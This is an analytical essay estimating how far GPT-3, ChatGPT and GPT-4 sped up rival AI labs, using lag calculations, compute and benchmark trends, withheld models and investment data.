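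One model, Google's chatbot Meena from January 2020, does support the lower figure. It used about a third as much training compute as GPT-3, and if the largest models had kept growing at the trend rate from there, one would have reached GPT-3's compute in about August 2020. But Meena also passes Cottier's compute threshold, and he does not count it as GPT-3-like, so a model with as much compute as GPT-3 would not necessarily have matched it in other respects.

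The third estimate comes from an offhand remark to Cottier by a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher said GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier", but stressed that it was hard to know. The remark is about how much GPT-3 sped up other laboratories (s), but Cottier used it to estimate how early GPT-3 itself was (L + s). If s was 12 months and DeepMind's lag (L) was seven, GPT-3 came 19 months early.

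The interval of five to 17 months is too narrow. Two of the three estimates, 25 months and two months, lie outside it. Cottier gave each estimate a margin of ten months either way, and treating their errors as independent shrinks the combined margin to about six. But the first two estimates use the same data. If all three errors moved together, the interval would run from one month to 21. The ten-month margin is also doubtful. It is one standard deviation of the trend readings with the 75-month reading left out, which would normally cover about two-thirds of cases, not 90%. Cottier acknowledges that his interval should probably be wider. The trends suggest that GPT-3 was early, but they are too imprecise to show whether it was early by a few months or a year and a half.

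### How much did it speed up DeepMind and Google?

Cottier adjusted the 11-month figure to reach his guess of six months for the follower speed-up, with an interval of one to 18 months. He lowered the figure partly because the top developers had been growing more interested in language models since about 2018, which the compute trends did not fully reflect. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

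His best source on DeepMind was Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving said that the people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, months before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". GPT-3 therefore influenced a project that DeepMind had already started. DeepMind began the final training run more than five months after the paper, so it had time to change the plan or ask for more chips.

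Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising. She thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale and Google already had the resources to do it. But she could not guess when that would have happened or say whether Google would have made it a priority. Her account fits Cottier's view that OpenAI reached that scale first mainly because it was willing to spend the money.

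Another developer may also have had a similar model nearly ready and held it back because the credit had already gone to GPT-3. Cottier thinks this is less than 50% likely, since such a developer would probably have improved its model and published within six months, and nobody did. But DeepMind finished a better model within seven months and didn't announce it for a year, so the lack of publications is weak evidence.

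### Thirteen months against eleven

With a lag of seven months and a speed-up of six, the formula gives

L + s = 7 + 6 = 13 months.

That is close to the 11 months from trends, but the two only weakly confirm each other, because Cottier got the six months by adjusting the 11. The opinion of the researcher at the safety laboratory also went into both figures.

Cottier's starting point was also questionable. He used the trend estimate as a first guess for s alone, but it measures how early GPT-3 arrived, which corresponds to L + s. If GPT-3 came 11 months early and DeepMind needed seven to match it, the speed-up was four months. Elsewhere in the study, Cottier also uses his six-month figure as the time another developer would have needed to reach GPT-3's capabilities if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers. Taken literally, this means that a rival would have succeeded in November 2020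 without the papers, a month before DeepMind succeeded with them. His intervals are wide enough to include values that are consistent with each other, but the central estimates can't all be right.

Those wide intervals also make it easy for the results to agree. A speed-up of one to 18 months puts L + s between eight and 25 months, and the trends give a range of five to 17 months. Any pair of results between eight and 17 months would have looked consistent.

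Finally, the seven-month lag is measured from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training run, while the compute trends use only publication dates. Measured by publication dates, DeepMind's lag was about 19 months, and adding six gives 25. HyperCLOVA's 12-month lag would then be the lower bound on the acceleration, provided GPT-3 slowed nobody down. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-3 brought its level of capability forward by at least seven months and probably by about a year. The lower figure depends mostly on Gopher's training date and is much more certain than the upper one.

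### How the knowledge spread

Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up work on the models that followed GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper attracted little publicity at first. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and published it without the usual blog post, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak for six weeks. In mid-July 2020, people with access to the API began to post demonstrations on Twitter, the most popular of which showed GPT-3 writing working code. Searches peaked within about a week. Cottier is very unsure whether this excitement influenced the leading laboratories, whose researchers could judge the paper for themselves. If it did, DeepMind's catch-up time should be counted from the July demonstrations, only five months before it finished Gopher.

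Developers normally find good training settings by running many small experiments, and the technical details in the GPT-3 paper let followers skip some of this work. Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3's settings saved anyone copying it about 8% of the total computing cost (90% interval: 1% to 20%). EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, adopted the settings for its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier puts the time saved at two weeks in one part of his study and a month in another.

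He also estimated how much sooner two models would have arrived if OpenAI had published its training code. GPT-NeoX-20B, which took EleutherAI about 14 months, would have arrived two months sooner (90% interval: one to six months). OPT-175B would have arrived only two weeks sooner (one to six weeks), because Meta had more engineers and more experience. EleutherAI lost perhaps another four weeks because it had to assemble its own training text. These are guesses based on the length of each project, but even the upper ends of the intervals are much shorter than Meta's 23-month lag.

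EleutherAI wanted to match GPT-3, but computing power was the greater obstacle. Even with free chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, it could train GPT-NeoX-20B with only about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and publishing the code would not have eased that shortage.

EleutherAI and Meta relied on Megatron-LM, a free program from Nvidia for training very large models. A graduate student who had copied GPT-2 told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high school student could do it. Nvidia first released the program in September 2019, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen GPT-3. Most of its help therefore counts as independent progress and adds nothing to s, even though it shortened the lag.

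Staff who left OpenAI also took knowledge with them. At least six people who wrote the GPT-3 paper, including Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, went on to found Anthropic. One reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after the company started. Nobody has confirmed that date. Because these researchers had written the paper themselves, keeping it secret would not have slowed them much. GPT-3 therefore sped Anthropic up a lot compared with a world where OpenAI never built the model, but almost not at all compared with one where OpenAI built it and kept it secret.

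Followers also helped one another. EleutherAI released its training text as a public dataset called the Pile. Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, then published its own code and logbook. Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which developers each release a tool, a dataset or a few details until outsiders can build something that no single developer released. He considers software tools the most important of these, followed by the details that accumulate in research papers.

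These chains make it harder to judge how much credit the leader deserves. EleutherAI was trying to copy GPT-3 and might never have built the Pile if GPT-3 hadn't existed, so some of the help Meta got from EleutherAI traces back to OpenAI. But DeepMind and Google already had their own code, data and chips. Cottier is 90% confident that training code published a year or more after a new model speeds up the top developers by no more than a month. The chains probably had little effect on when the first rival matched GPT-3, and a much larger effect on how many others could follow.

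## ChatGPT and the investment that followed it

GPT-3 had shown rivals that very large language models were worth paying for. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at least two of those rivals had chatbots of their own that they were keeping from the public. ChatGPT let anyone type a question and get an answer in ordinary prose. It ran on GPT-3.5, an improved successor to GPT-3. Within five months, the other companies had all made their moves:

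| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red" | 1 to 31 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI | 32 to 62 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard, for selected testers | 68 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft unveils a chatbot in its search engine, Bing | 69 |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic releases its chatbot, Claude | 104 |
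| 20 April 2023 | Google merges its two main AI laboratories | 141 |

### What Google and Anthropic already had

Google unveiled LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021. By the summer of 2022 it was fluent enough that Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed it was sentient. Robison (2022) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says 'broken' Google Voice assistant proves...* that Pichai, Google's chief executive, was still denying this on stage that September. Google therefore had a chatbot before ChatGPT, but accounts differ on how good it was.

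Grant and Metz wrote in the New York Times in December 2022 that Google had already built a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, however, Pichai called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT and said that Google had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The version Pichai saw was too toxic to release, and Google let the public try only a restricted one, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Pichai has some reason to blame the delay on high standards, but he has no reason to invent a missing training step, so Google probably had the underlying model but hadn't done the work needed to make it fit for the public.

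Anthropic seems to have been closer. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, puts the end of training in the summer, about three months before OpenAI launched what he calls a similar product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried that releasing Claude would set off a race.

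Amodei's decision is rare evidence of what happens when a laboratory holds a model back. If Anthropic had released Claude at the end of August 2022, the public would have had a capable chatbot three months before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. If the model was ready in spring, the gap could have been about six months. NDTV quotes Amodei's estimate from a later podcast that "probably the world gained a few months".

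Some outsiders have speculated that OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly because its staff had heard how good Claude was. If so, Claude sped up ChatGPT's launch before Anthropic had released anything. Three to six months would still be the right estimate of what a release would have added, but it would understate the effect of building Claude.

### Why the product lags say so little

Anthropic released Claude about three and a half months after ChatGPT (Willison, 2023), but by then it had held the model for at least six and a half months and perhaps ten. Claude passes Vermont's test of independence from ChatGPT's release because Anthropic finished it before ChatGPT was public. Anthropic presumably kept improving Claude in the meantime, so the model it released was not exactly the one it had withheld, but the lag clearly doesn't measure how long Anthropic needed to build a chatbot.

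A lag in capability also depends on how long OpenAI waited. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that a few of the company's leaders had started using technology similar to ChatGPT early the previous summer. That means OpenAI had it at least five and a half months before the launch. If Anthropic finished Claude at the end of August, its lag in capability was

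3.5 + 5.5 − 6.5 = 2.5 months.

If it finished in the middle of May, the lag was

3.5 + 5.5 − 10 = −1 month,

which would put Anthropic ahead. OpenAI may well have had its model for some time before showing it to Microsoft, and every extra month would put Anthropic a month further behind. The public dates can't settle which company got there first.

Smith added that AI developments Microsoft had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023. His remark shows how surprised Microsoft was, but it is little evidence of how much difference ChatGPT's release made. Claude was already finished and LaMDA was in testing, so people would not have had to wait until 2033 for a chatbot even if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back.

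Google's 68 days are no more informative. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced Bard only for "trusted testers", with wider access to follow in the coming weeks. Google ran Bard on a much smaller version of LaMDA because it needed less computing power and could serve more people. On that date Google had not built a new model to match ChatGPT or released a product to the public. Measuring from LaMDA's unveiling would put Google more than a year ahead of OpenAI, which would be just as misleading, since LaMDA lacked the training that made ChatGPT usable.

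The 69 days between the launches of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot don't measure a competitor's ability to catch up, because Bing's chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI.

### Google's code red

Google's reaction is the clearest case of a rival changing its plans because of ChatGPT. Grant and Metz reported, based on a memo and an audio recording obtained by The New York Times, that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved staff from its research, Trust and Safety and other departments to new AI products until its developer conference in May. It also asked its founders for help, as Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that every Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

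ChatGPT probably prompted these changes, since they came soon after it and the memo tied them directly to it. But they mainly concerned products. Google had spent years on chatbots and already used language models to improve its search results, and Pichai says it was working out how to release LaMDA. Reassigning people from Trust and Safety makes much more sense if the remaining obstacle was making the chatbot acceptable to the public than if Google still had to learn how to build one.

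Microsoft may have influenced the exact date of Bard's announcement more than ChatGPT did. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* notes that Google rushed to introduce Bard one day before Microsoft had planned to unveil the new Bing. If Google was trying to announce first, it chose the date because of Bing, even though ChatGPT was the reason for the hurry.

The case that ChatGPT caused the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is weaker. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned both laboratories but ran them separately until April 2023. Brain's parent division had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, while DeepMind was better known for programs that played games and predicted the shapes of proteins. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's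 latest move to avoid falling behind. The article also noted that in February 2023 Alphabet had stopped listing DeepMind among its long-term bets and begun counting it as a corporate cost, because other parts of the company were using its technology.

In a memo published by Google DeepMind (2023), Demis Hassabis, who became head of the combined laboratory, told staff that the merger would help them move faster and that its leaders had been coordinating "over recent months". That coordination could have started before or after ChatGPT's release, and the memo does not mention OpenAI. Alphabet had another reason to merge the laboratories, because both were training increasingly expensive language models. The dates are consistent with ChatGPT causing the merger, but also with it only hastening a decision that rising costs would have forced a year later.

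Whatever its cause, the merger came too late to affect Bard's launch. Its effects would show up in later models such as Gemini, which Google intended to match GPT-4.

### Microsoft's earlier plans

Microsoft's investment also looks like a reaction to ChatGPT. The company put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, according to Quartz (2026). It then invested $10 billion in January 2023, within nine weeks of the launch.

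However, Microsoft had been planning the investment since at least spring 2022. In an email that April, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to the early days of the personal computer, when IBM was the larger partner. The email became public in 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and GeekWire reports that Nadella wrote it as the company prepared to invest the $10 billion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared in October, almost six weeks before ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported on the proposed deal on 10 January, citing sources who said that the companies had been discussing it for months. Documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing it.

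ChatGPT therefore can't have prompted the talks, but it may have affected the outcome. In October the size of the investment was unclear, and in January the terms could still change. Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Those documents were written after the launch, so they can't show what Microsoft expected when it began negotiating, and ChatGPT's popularity may have raised the target.

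Microsoft also started work on Bing chat before ChatGPT came out. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, explained in the company's *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI had shared its next model in the summer of 2022. It was much more powerful than GPT-3.5, and seeing it inspired his team to explore using it in search. Microsoft was testing a chatbot on the public before ChatGPT's release. In November 2022, users in India complained that the chatbot, which went by Bing chat's internal codename "Sydney", was rude, according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. ChatGPT's success may still have persuaded Microsoft to launch sooner or more boldly.

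If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT but had still supplied Microsoft, the public might have got a chatbot based on a better model about ten weeks later, from a company directly attacking Google's search business. Google would probably have declared its code red then.

### Did the release change much?

ChatGPT may only have brought forward what was about to happen. Some observers in 2023 guessed that Google was about six months from releasing its own chatbot. In 2025, Pichai said Google would probably have launched "maybe a few months down the line", as quoted by Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*. On Cheeky Pint the following year, he said nine months.

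These figures estimate L + s directly, if Google would have been the next company to release a chatbot. Its lag to the Bard announcement was 2.2 months, so the follower speed-up is

6 − 2.2 = 3.8 months

on the observers' guess, and 6.8 months on Pichai's longer one. Pichai knows more about Google's plans than anyone outside the company, but he is also the person whose record looks better if Google was nearly ready. Either way, the speed-up applies to releasing a chatbot. For the ability to build the underlying model it is close to zero, because Google had LaMDA already.

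The other reading concerns investment. Suppose ChatGPT leads a company to order a data centre in 2023 instead of 2025, and the company uses it to train a model in 2026. For that model, s could be as much as two years, even if s was only four months for the company's first chatbot.

Perrigo writes that ChatGPT set off a frenzy of investment, and Anthropic benefited from it even though it had held Claude back. By 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google, and had grown from about 50 people to about 500. It needed the money to train models. Amodei said that Claude 3, released in March 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected training a frontier model to cost about $1 billion that year. If, without ChatGPT, investors had taken another two years to become interested, Anthropic could not have kept up.

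But the two readings are not fully independent. If Google or Microsoft would have released a popular chatbot within six months, and investors would have reacted to it in the same way, then the money also came at most six months early. The release brought budgets forward by years only if ChatGPT caused alarm that the chatbots that would probably have come out instead would not have caused.

ChatGPT may have set off investment that another product would not have. Google's restricted release of LaMDA in 2022 led to no similar rush. Search advertising brought in most of Google's revenue, and a former employee told Grant and Metz that users who get a perfect answer have no reason to click on an advertisement. Without ChatGPT, Google might have added AI to search gradually, without alarming any company into doubling its budget. ChatGPT's popularity also surprised OpenAI and Microsoft, so an equally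 capable product might not have had the same success.

If OpenAI had merely withheld ChatGPT, a delay of several months in the spending seems more likely than one of several years, mainly because of Bing chat. Microsoft had the money, a stronger model and a strong incentive to draw attention to it. If OpenAI had never existed, there would have been no Bing chat either, and no group of former OpenAI researchers to found Anthropic. One guess is that a similar chatbot would then have taken three to seven years longer, though there is little support for that figure.

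### What the rise in capital spending can show

The most striking evidence for the second reading is the cloud companies' capital spending, which is what they pay for lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI reported in its June 2026 newsletter that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. It reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's trend pointed to $770 billion for all of 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Pichai says Google's annual spending has gone from $30 billion to about $180 billion.

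A rise after an event does not show that the event caused it. Microsoft's payments to OpenAI jumped fivefold just after ChatGPT's release, but Microsoft was already preparing the larger payment seven months before the release.

With the cloud companies, the missing figure is what they would have spent anyway. Quadrupling in three years means growing by about 59% a year, from roughly $39 billion a quarter. The share of today's spending that the AI boom accounts for depends on how fast it would have grown without one:

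| Assumed growth without the boom | Quarterly spending by early 2026 | Extra spending due to the boom |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | $67 billion | $89 billion |
| 40% a year | $107 billion | $49 billion |
| 59% a year | $156 billion | none |

The last row is unrealistic, since companies would hardly have spent so much on AI chips without a boom in AI. But even the $89 billion in the first row would be the effect of the whole boom, of which ChatGPT's release was only one part. GPT-4 and many later models came out in the same three years, and AI companies gained many paying customers. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them grows three- to fourfold. With that much demand, cloud companies would be buying chips in 2026 whether or not ChatGPT's release had alarmed them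 in 2022.

Some of that demand presumably also came from ChatGPT, because it introduced so many people to chatbots. But how much of it the release caused depends on how soon Bing, Bard or Claude would have introduced them instead, which the spending figures don't show. Better evidence would be a comparison of the budgets these companies approved for 2023 and 2024 before 30 November 2022 with those they approved in the months after.

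## GPT-4's year in the lead

ChatGPT caught Google without a finished product. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, put rivals behind in the underlying technology as well. It accepts text and images and replies in text. On a simulated bar exam it scored in the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also compared it with the best language models from other developers:

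| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best outside language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions | 86.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| GSM-8K: school mathematics | 92.0% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| HumanEval: short programs | 67.0% | 48.1% | 26.2% |

On the first two tests, the best outside models were about level with GPT-3.5. (The mathematics score flatters GPT-4 somewhat, because OpenAI put some of that benchmark's practice questions in its training data.)

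Nobody else released a model as good as GPT-4 for almost a year. Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023 and released it in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024.

Some accounts, including The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, date Opus to February. They follow Epoch AI, which took the date from the model's technical name, claude-3-opus-20240229. That date identifies the version, and Epoch AI's own table gives 4 March as the publication date. Using the public release date instead lengthens GPT-4's lead by only four days, from 352 to 356.

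### What counted as a match

A company's own benchmark results are a poor way to tell when its model caught up with GPT-4. Google advertised that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4%, and noted that the two results came from different prompting techniques. In the comparison Anthropic published with Claude 3, Ultra scored 83.7%. Ultra was therefore either almost four points ahead of GPT-4 or almost three points behind, probably because the testers prompted it differently.

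Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* reported that Google also claimed record results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. But TechSpot's *Google unveils Gemini AI, a direct GPT competitor amid OpenAI's internal strife* described many of the leads as negligible, and *Google's Multimodal Challenger* called the presentation misleading. The public couldn't test Ultra in December because Google was still running safety checks. Bard got the smaller Gemini Pro that day, which was about as good as GPT-3.5. Google promised Ultra for "early next year" in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023).

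Understanding AI's *Claude 3* tested Ultra and Opus on the same tasks after both had been released. Ultra was worse than GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's November 2023 update, in several ways. Opus did better than GPT-4 on some tasks and worse on others, and the reviewer could not pick a winner. Opus is therefore the safer choice for the first model to match GPT-4, although Ultra may have equalled the original GPT-4 a few weeks earlier.

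The catch-up date is slightly later on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Versions of GPT-4 led its ranking from May 2023, when the site added the model, until Opus passed them on 26 March 2024, as ForkLog reported. In *The king is dead* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up". By 12 April an updated GPT-4 was back in first place, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024), although Opus still led on long prompts.

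The Arena date probably overstates the lag, because votes take time to accumulate and Opus had to beat the newest GPT-4, not the March 2023 version. ForkLog quotes a developer who noticed that even Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and cheapest model in its family, had overtaken the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

The third yardstick is Epoch AI's index, the ECI, on which Opus scores 126.9 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the index is better evidence that Opus matched GPT-4 than that it beat it. If GPT-4's true score were at the low end of its interval, 121.4, Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude 2, would still have scored two points lower. If it were at the high end, 133.4, the first rival to match it would have been an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, a lag of 19 months. That is an extreme case, since errors in the index tend to move both models' scores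 together.

### Twelve months or eighteen?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, gives August 2022 as the month GPT-4 finished training. That was three months before ChatGPT came out. The lag can therefore start from either of two dates:

| Event counted as the match | Months from GPT-4's release | Months from the end of its training |
|---|---|---|
| Google announces Gemini Ultra, 6 December 2023 | 8.8 | 15 to 16 |
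| Google releases Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | about 11 | about 18 |
| Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | 11.7 | 18 to 19 |
| Opus tops Chatbot Arena, 26 March 2024 | 12.4 | 19 to 20 |

It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI was really a year and a half ahead. But the right-hand column starts when OpenAI finished training its model and ends when the public saw the rival's. It corrects for the leader's wait and ignores the follower's. With the correction for withheld models applied to both companies, Anthropic's lag in capability was

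11.7 + 7 − w_B = 18.7 − w_B months,

where w_B is how long Anthropic had Opus before releasing it. If it waited one month, it was almost 18 months behind. If it waited seven, as OpenAI did, it was just under 12 months behind. Without Anthropic's training dates, 18 to 19 months is only an upper limit.

Google published Ultra's scores on 6 December, so it had the model at least two months before releasing it. This narrows the range a little. If Ultra matched GPT-4 at all, Google was no more than about 16 months behind.

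The date GPT-4 "finished training" is also imprecise, because OpenAI kept refining the model until its launch. For exam questions, the August date is probably about right, because OpenAI found that the basic model did as well on multiple-choice exams as the version refined with human feedback. But the model later improved in other ways. According to OpenAI, the final version could handle longer documents and solved some problems better than the versions outside testers had tried.

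### Secrecy, computing power and money

The GPT-3 paper had given rivals most of what they needed to build a similar model. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed only that the model was a transformer refined with human feedback. It gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety as reasons.

This makes it unlikely that anyone matched GPT-4 by copying its design, unless they learned of it from OpenAI's staff. But secrecy doesn't reduce the total acceleration, because it lengthens L by as much as it reduces s. We should therefore expect a long lag after a secretive release even if the leader was no further ahead than usual.

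The effect is hard to see in practice. Naver announced HyperCLOVA 12 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and Claude 3 Opus came out 11.7 months after GPT-4. Secrecy may have lengthened the second lag and stronger competition may have shortened it, but two cases are too few to tell how much each mattered.

OpenAI also gave its rivals useful information. Anyone could pay to use GPT-4, study its answers and train on them. The technical report showed that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error rate on a set of its own code by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. OpenAI had also predicted how GPT-4 would do on many of the HumanEval programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much. A rival's board deciding whether to pay for a giant training run now had evidence that such a run would work and that engineers could forecast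 some of the results. Learning from GPT-4 in these ways is imitation in the broad sense, and keeping the architecture secret could not have prevented it.

Computing power was the other obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, almost 70 times as many as for GPT-3. Its more speculative estimate for Claude 2, released in July 2023, is 3.9 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth of GPT-4's total. If that is right, Anthropic would have needed more chips to match GPT-4 that summer, or better methods to make up for having fewer, even if it had known how OpenAI did it.

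The need for chips explains the long lag, but it doesn't show how long rivals would have taken without OpenAI. That depends on whether they had already ordered the chips or ordered them because of ChatGPT or GPT-4.

The compute needed to match GPT-4 also fell. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 125.4 on the index, practically the same as GPT-4, with about a seventh of the compute. So a laboratory that never raised the money for a GPT-4-sized training run could still have matched GPT-4 a year or two later by waiting for better methods. Some of the reduction in compute may have come from imitation, since developers could by then train on GPT-4's answers.

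Gemini is the best evidence for prompted investment. Google began it after ChatGPT's release, and SiliconANGLE (2023) described the company as having scrambled to catch up ever since. A project that starts after the leader's release can't pass Vermont's test of independence. But Google would surely have trained a successor to its existing models at some point anyway, since they were the best language models from outside OpenAI on six of the seven benchmarks in OpenAI's comparison.

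It is also unclear which release to credit. If ChatGPT led Google to start Gemini, the time saved counts toward ChatGPT's s, and Google would have built Gemini even if OpenAI had not released GPT-4. GPT-4 gave Google a higher target and perhaps a larger budget, but Google was already hurrying when GPT-4 came out.

OpenAI tried to estimate these effects before the launch. It asked expert forecasters how changes to the release would affect "acceleration risk", which included faster AI progress and a race that lowered safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would both reduce this risk. OpenAI called the method experimental and did not publish the size of the predicted effects. It had also learned from earlier releases that quiet publicity does little when people can try an impressive new ability themselves. In a separate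 evaluation, it concluded that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to raise demand for competing products in other countries, and so prompt investment in them.

### Seven weeks at the top

No later model has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI found in 2026 that 17 models had taken first place on its index after GPT-4, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus is the first of the 17, so the lead changed hands 17 times including its victory over GPT-4, not 17 times afterwards, as The Decoder's wording suggests. The longest leads were:

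| Model | Days at the top | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

The drop from a year at the top to seven weeks overstates how much faster rivals caught up, because three of the five leads after GPT-4's ended when OpenAI replaced its own model. A catch-up lag ends only when a rival draws level. GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days, but no other company reached GPT-5's score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out.

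The same problem may affect GPT-4's record. Epoch AI has no index score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. If that version was better than the original GPT-4, the original led for less than eight months before OpenAI's own model overtook it. A rival would still have taken 11.7 months to match the original.

Two invented schedules show how misleading the comparison can be. In both, company A improves by 12 points a year and company B is always exactly 12 months behind. The only difference is how often they release:

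| Month | Yearly releases: A | Yearly releases: B | Releases every two months: A | Releases every two months: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 2 | | | 102 | 90 |
| 4 | | | 104 | 92 |
| 6 | | | 106 | 94 |
| 8 | | | 108 | 96 |
| 10 | | | 110 | 98 |
| 12 | 112 | 100 | 112 | 100 |

Under the first schedule, each of A's models stays at the top for 12 months. Under the second, each stays there for only two months because A keeps replacing it with a slightly better one. B needs 12 months to match a score of 100 under both schedules, so it is no faster at copying under the second.

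Company C now joins the second schedule. It works alone and, in every odd month, releases a model one point better than A's latest. Each model then leads for one month, and the catch-up lag also falls to one month, although nobody has copied anything. More competitors can shorten both measures just by making it more likely that somebody is close behind.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the best estimate, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by only half a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI expects several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

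Faster progress explains some of the rest. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A four-point lead that once lasted six months would now last about three. But a doubling of speed alone would cut 50 weeks to about 25, not to seven.

Direct measures of catch-up time have not fallen to seven weeks either. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four, from 2023 until about the end of 2025. Followers may have become faster since GPT-4, but how often the lead changes hands is weak evidence of that.

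### Was GPT-4 a year early?

The argument that GPT-4 sped up progress rests on how hard rivals were trying to catch up. Google had declared an emergency and merged its two main laboratories, and investors were pouring money into Anthropic. In 2020 DeepMind could keep Gopher unannounced for a year, but by 2023 a company with a model as good as GPT-4 had strong commercial reasons to release it. Even so, according to the hands-on tests, the Arena ranking and the index, no rival matched GPT-4 until 11 to 13 months after its release. Rivals would have taken even longer without what they had learned from OpenAI by then, so the acceleration would have been more than a year.

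The trend on Epoch AI's index gives roughly the same result. Opus scored one point higher than GPT-4, which is less than two months of progress at the trend's rate of eight points a year. If Opus was on trend, the trend would have reached GPT-4's score in January 2024, ten months after OpenAI did. This check is crude because GPT-4 itself helped set the trend and scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

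The best counterargument is that OpenAI may have slowed its closest rival, Google. Google had the strongest models outside OpenAI in early 2023, but then spent months moving staff onto products and reorganising its laboratories. It might have finished a successor sooner without pressure from OpenAI. If OpenAI had never existed, Google might also have employed some of the people who built GPT-4. Anthropic had already held back one model for fear of starting a race, so its release dates may be a poor guide to when it could have matched GPT-4.

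These points weaken the estimate most for a world without OpenAI. The acceleration would fall to six months only if competition from OpenAI had slowed some rival by almost six months more than OpenAI's example had sped it up. That is possible, but a world without OpenAI would also lack GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which pushed Google and others towards large language models.

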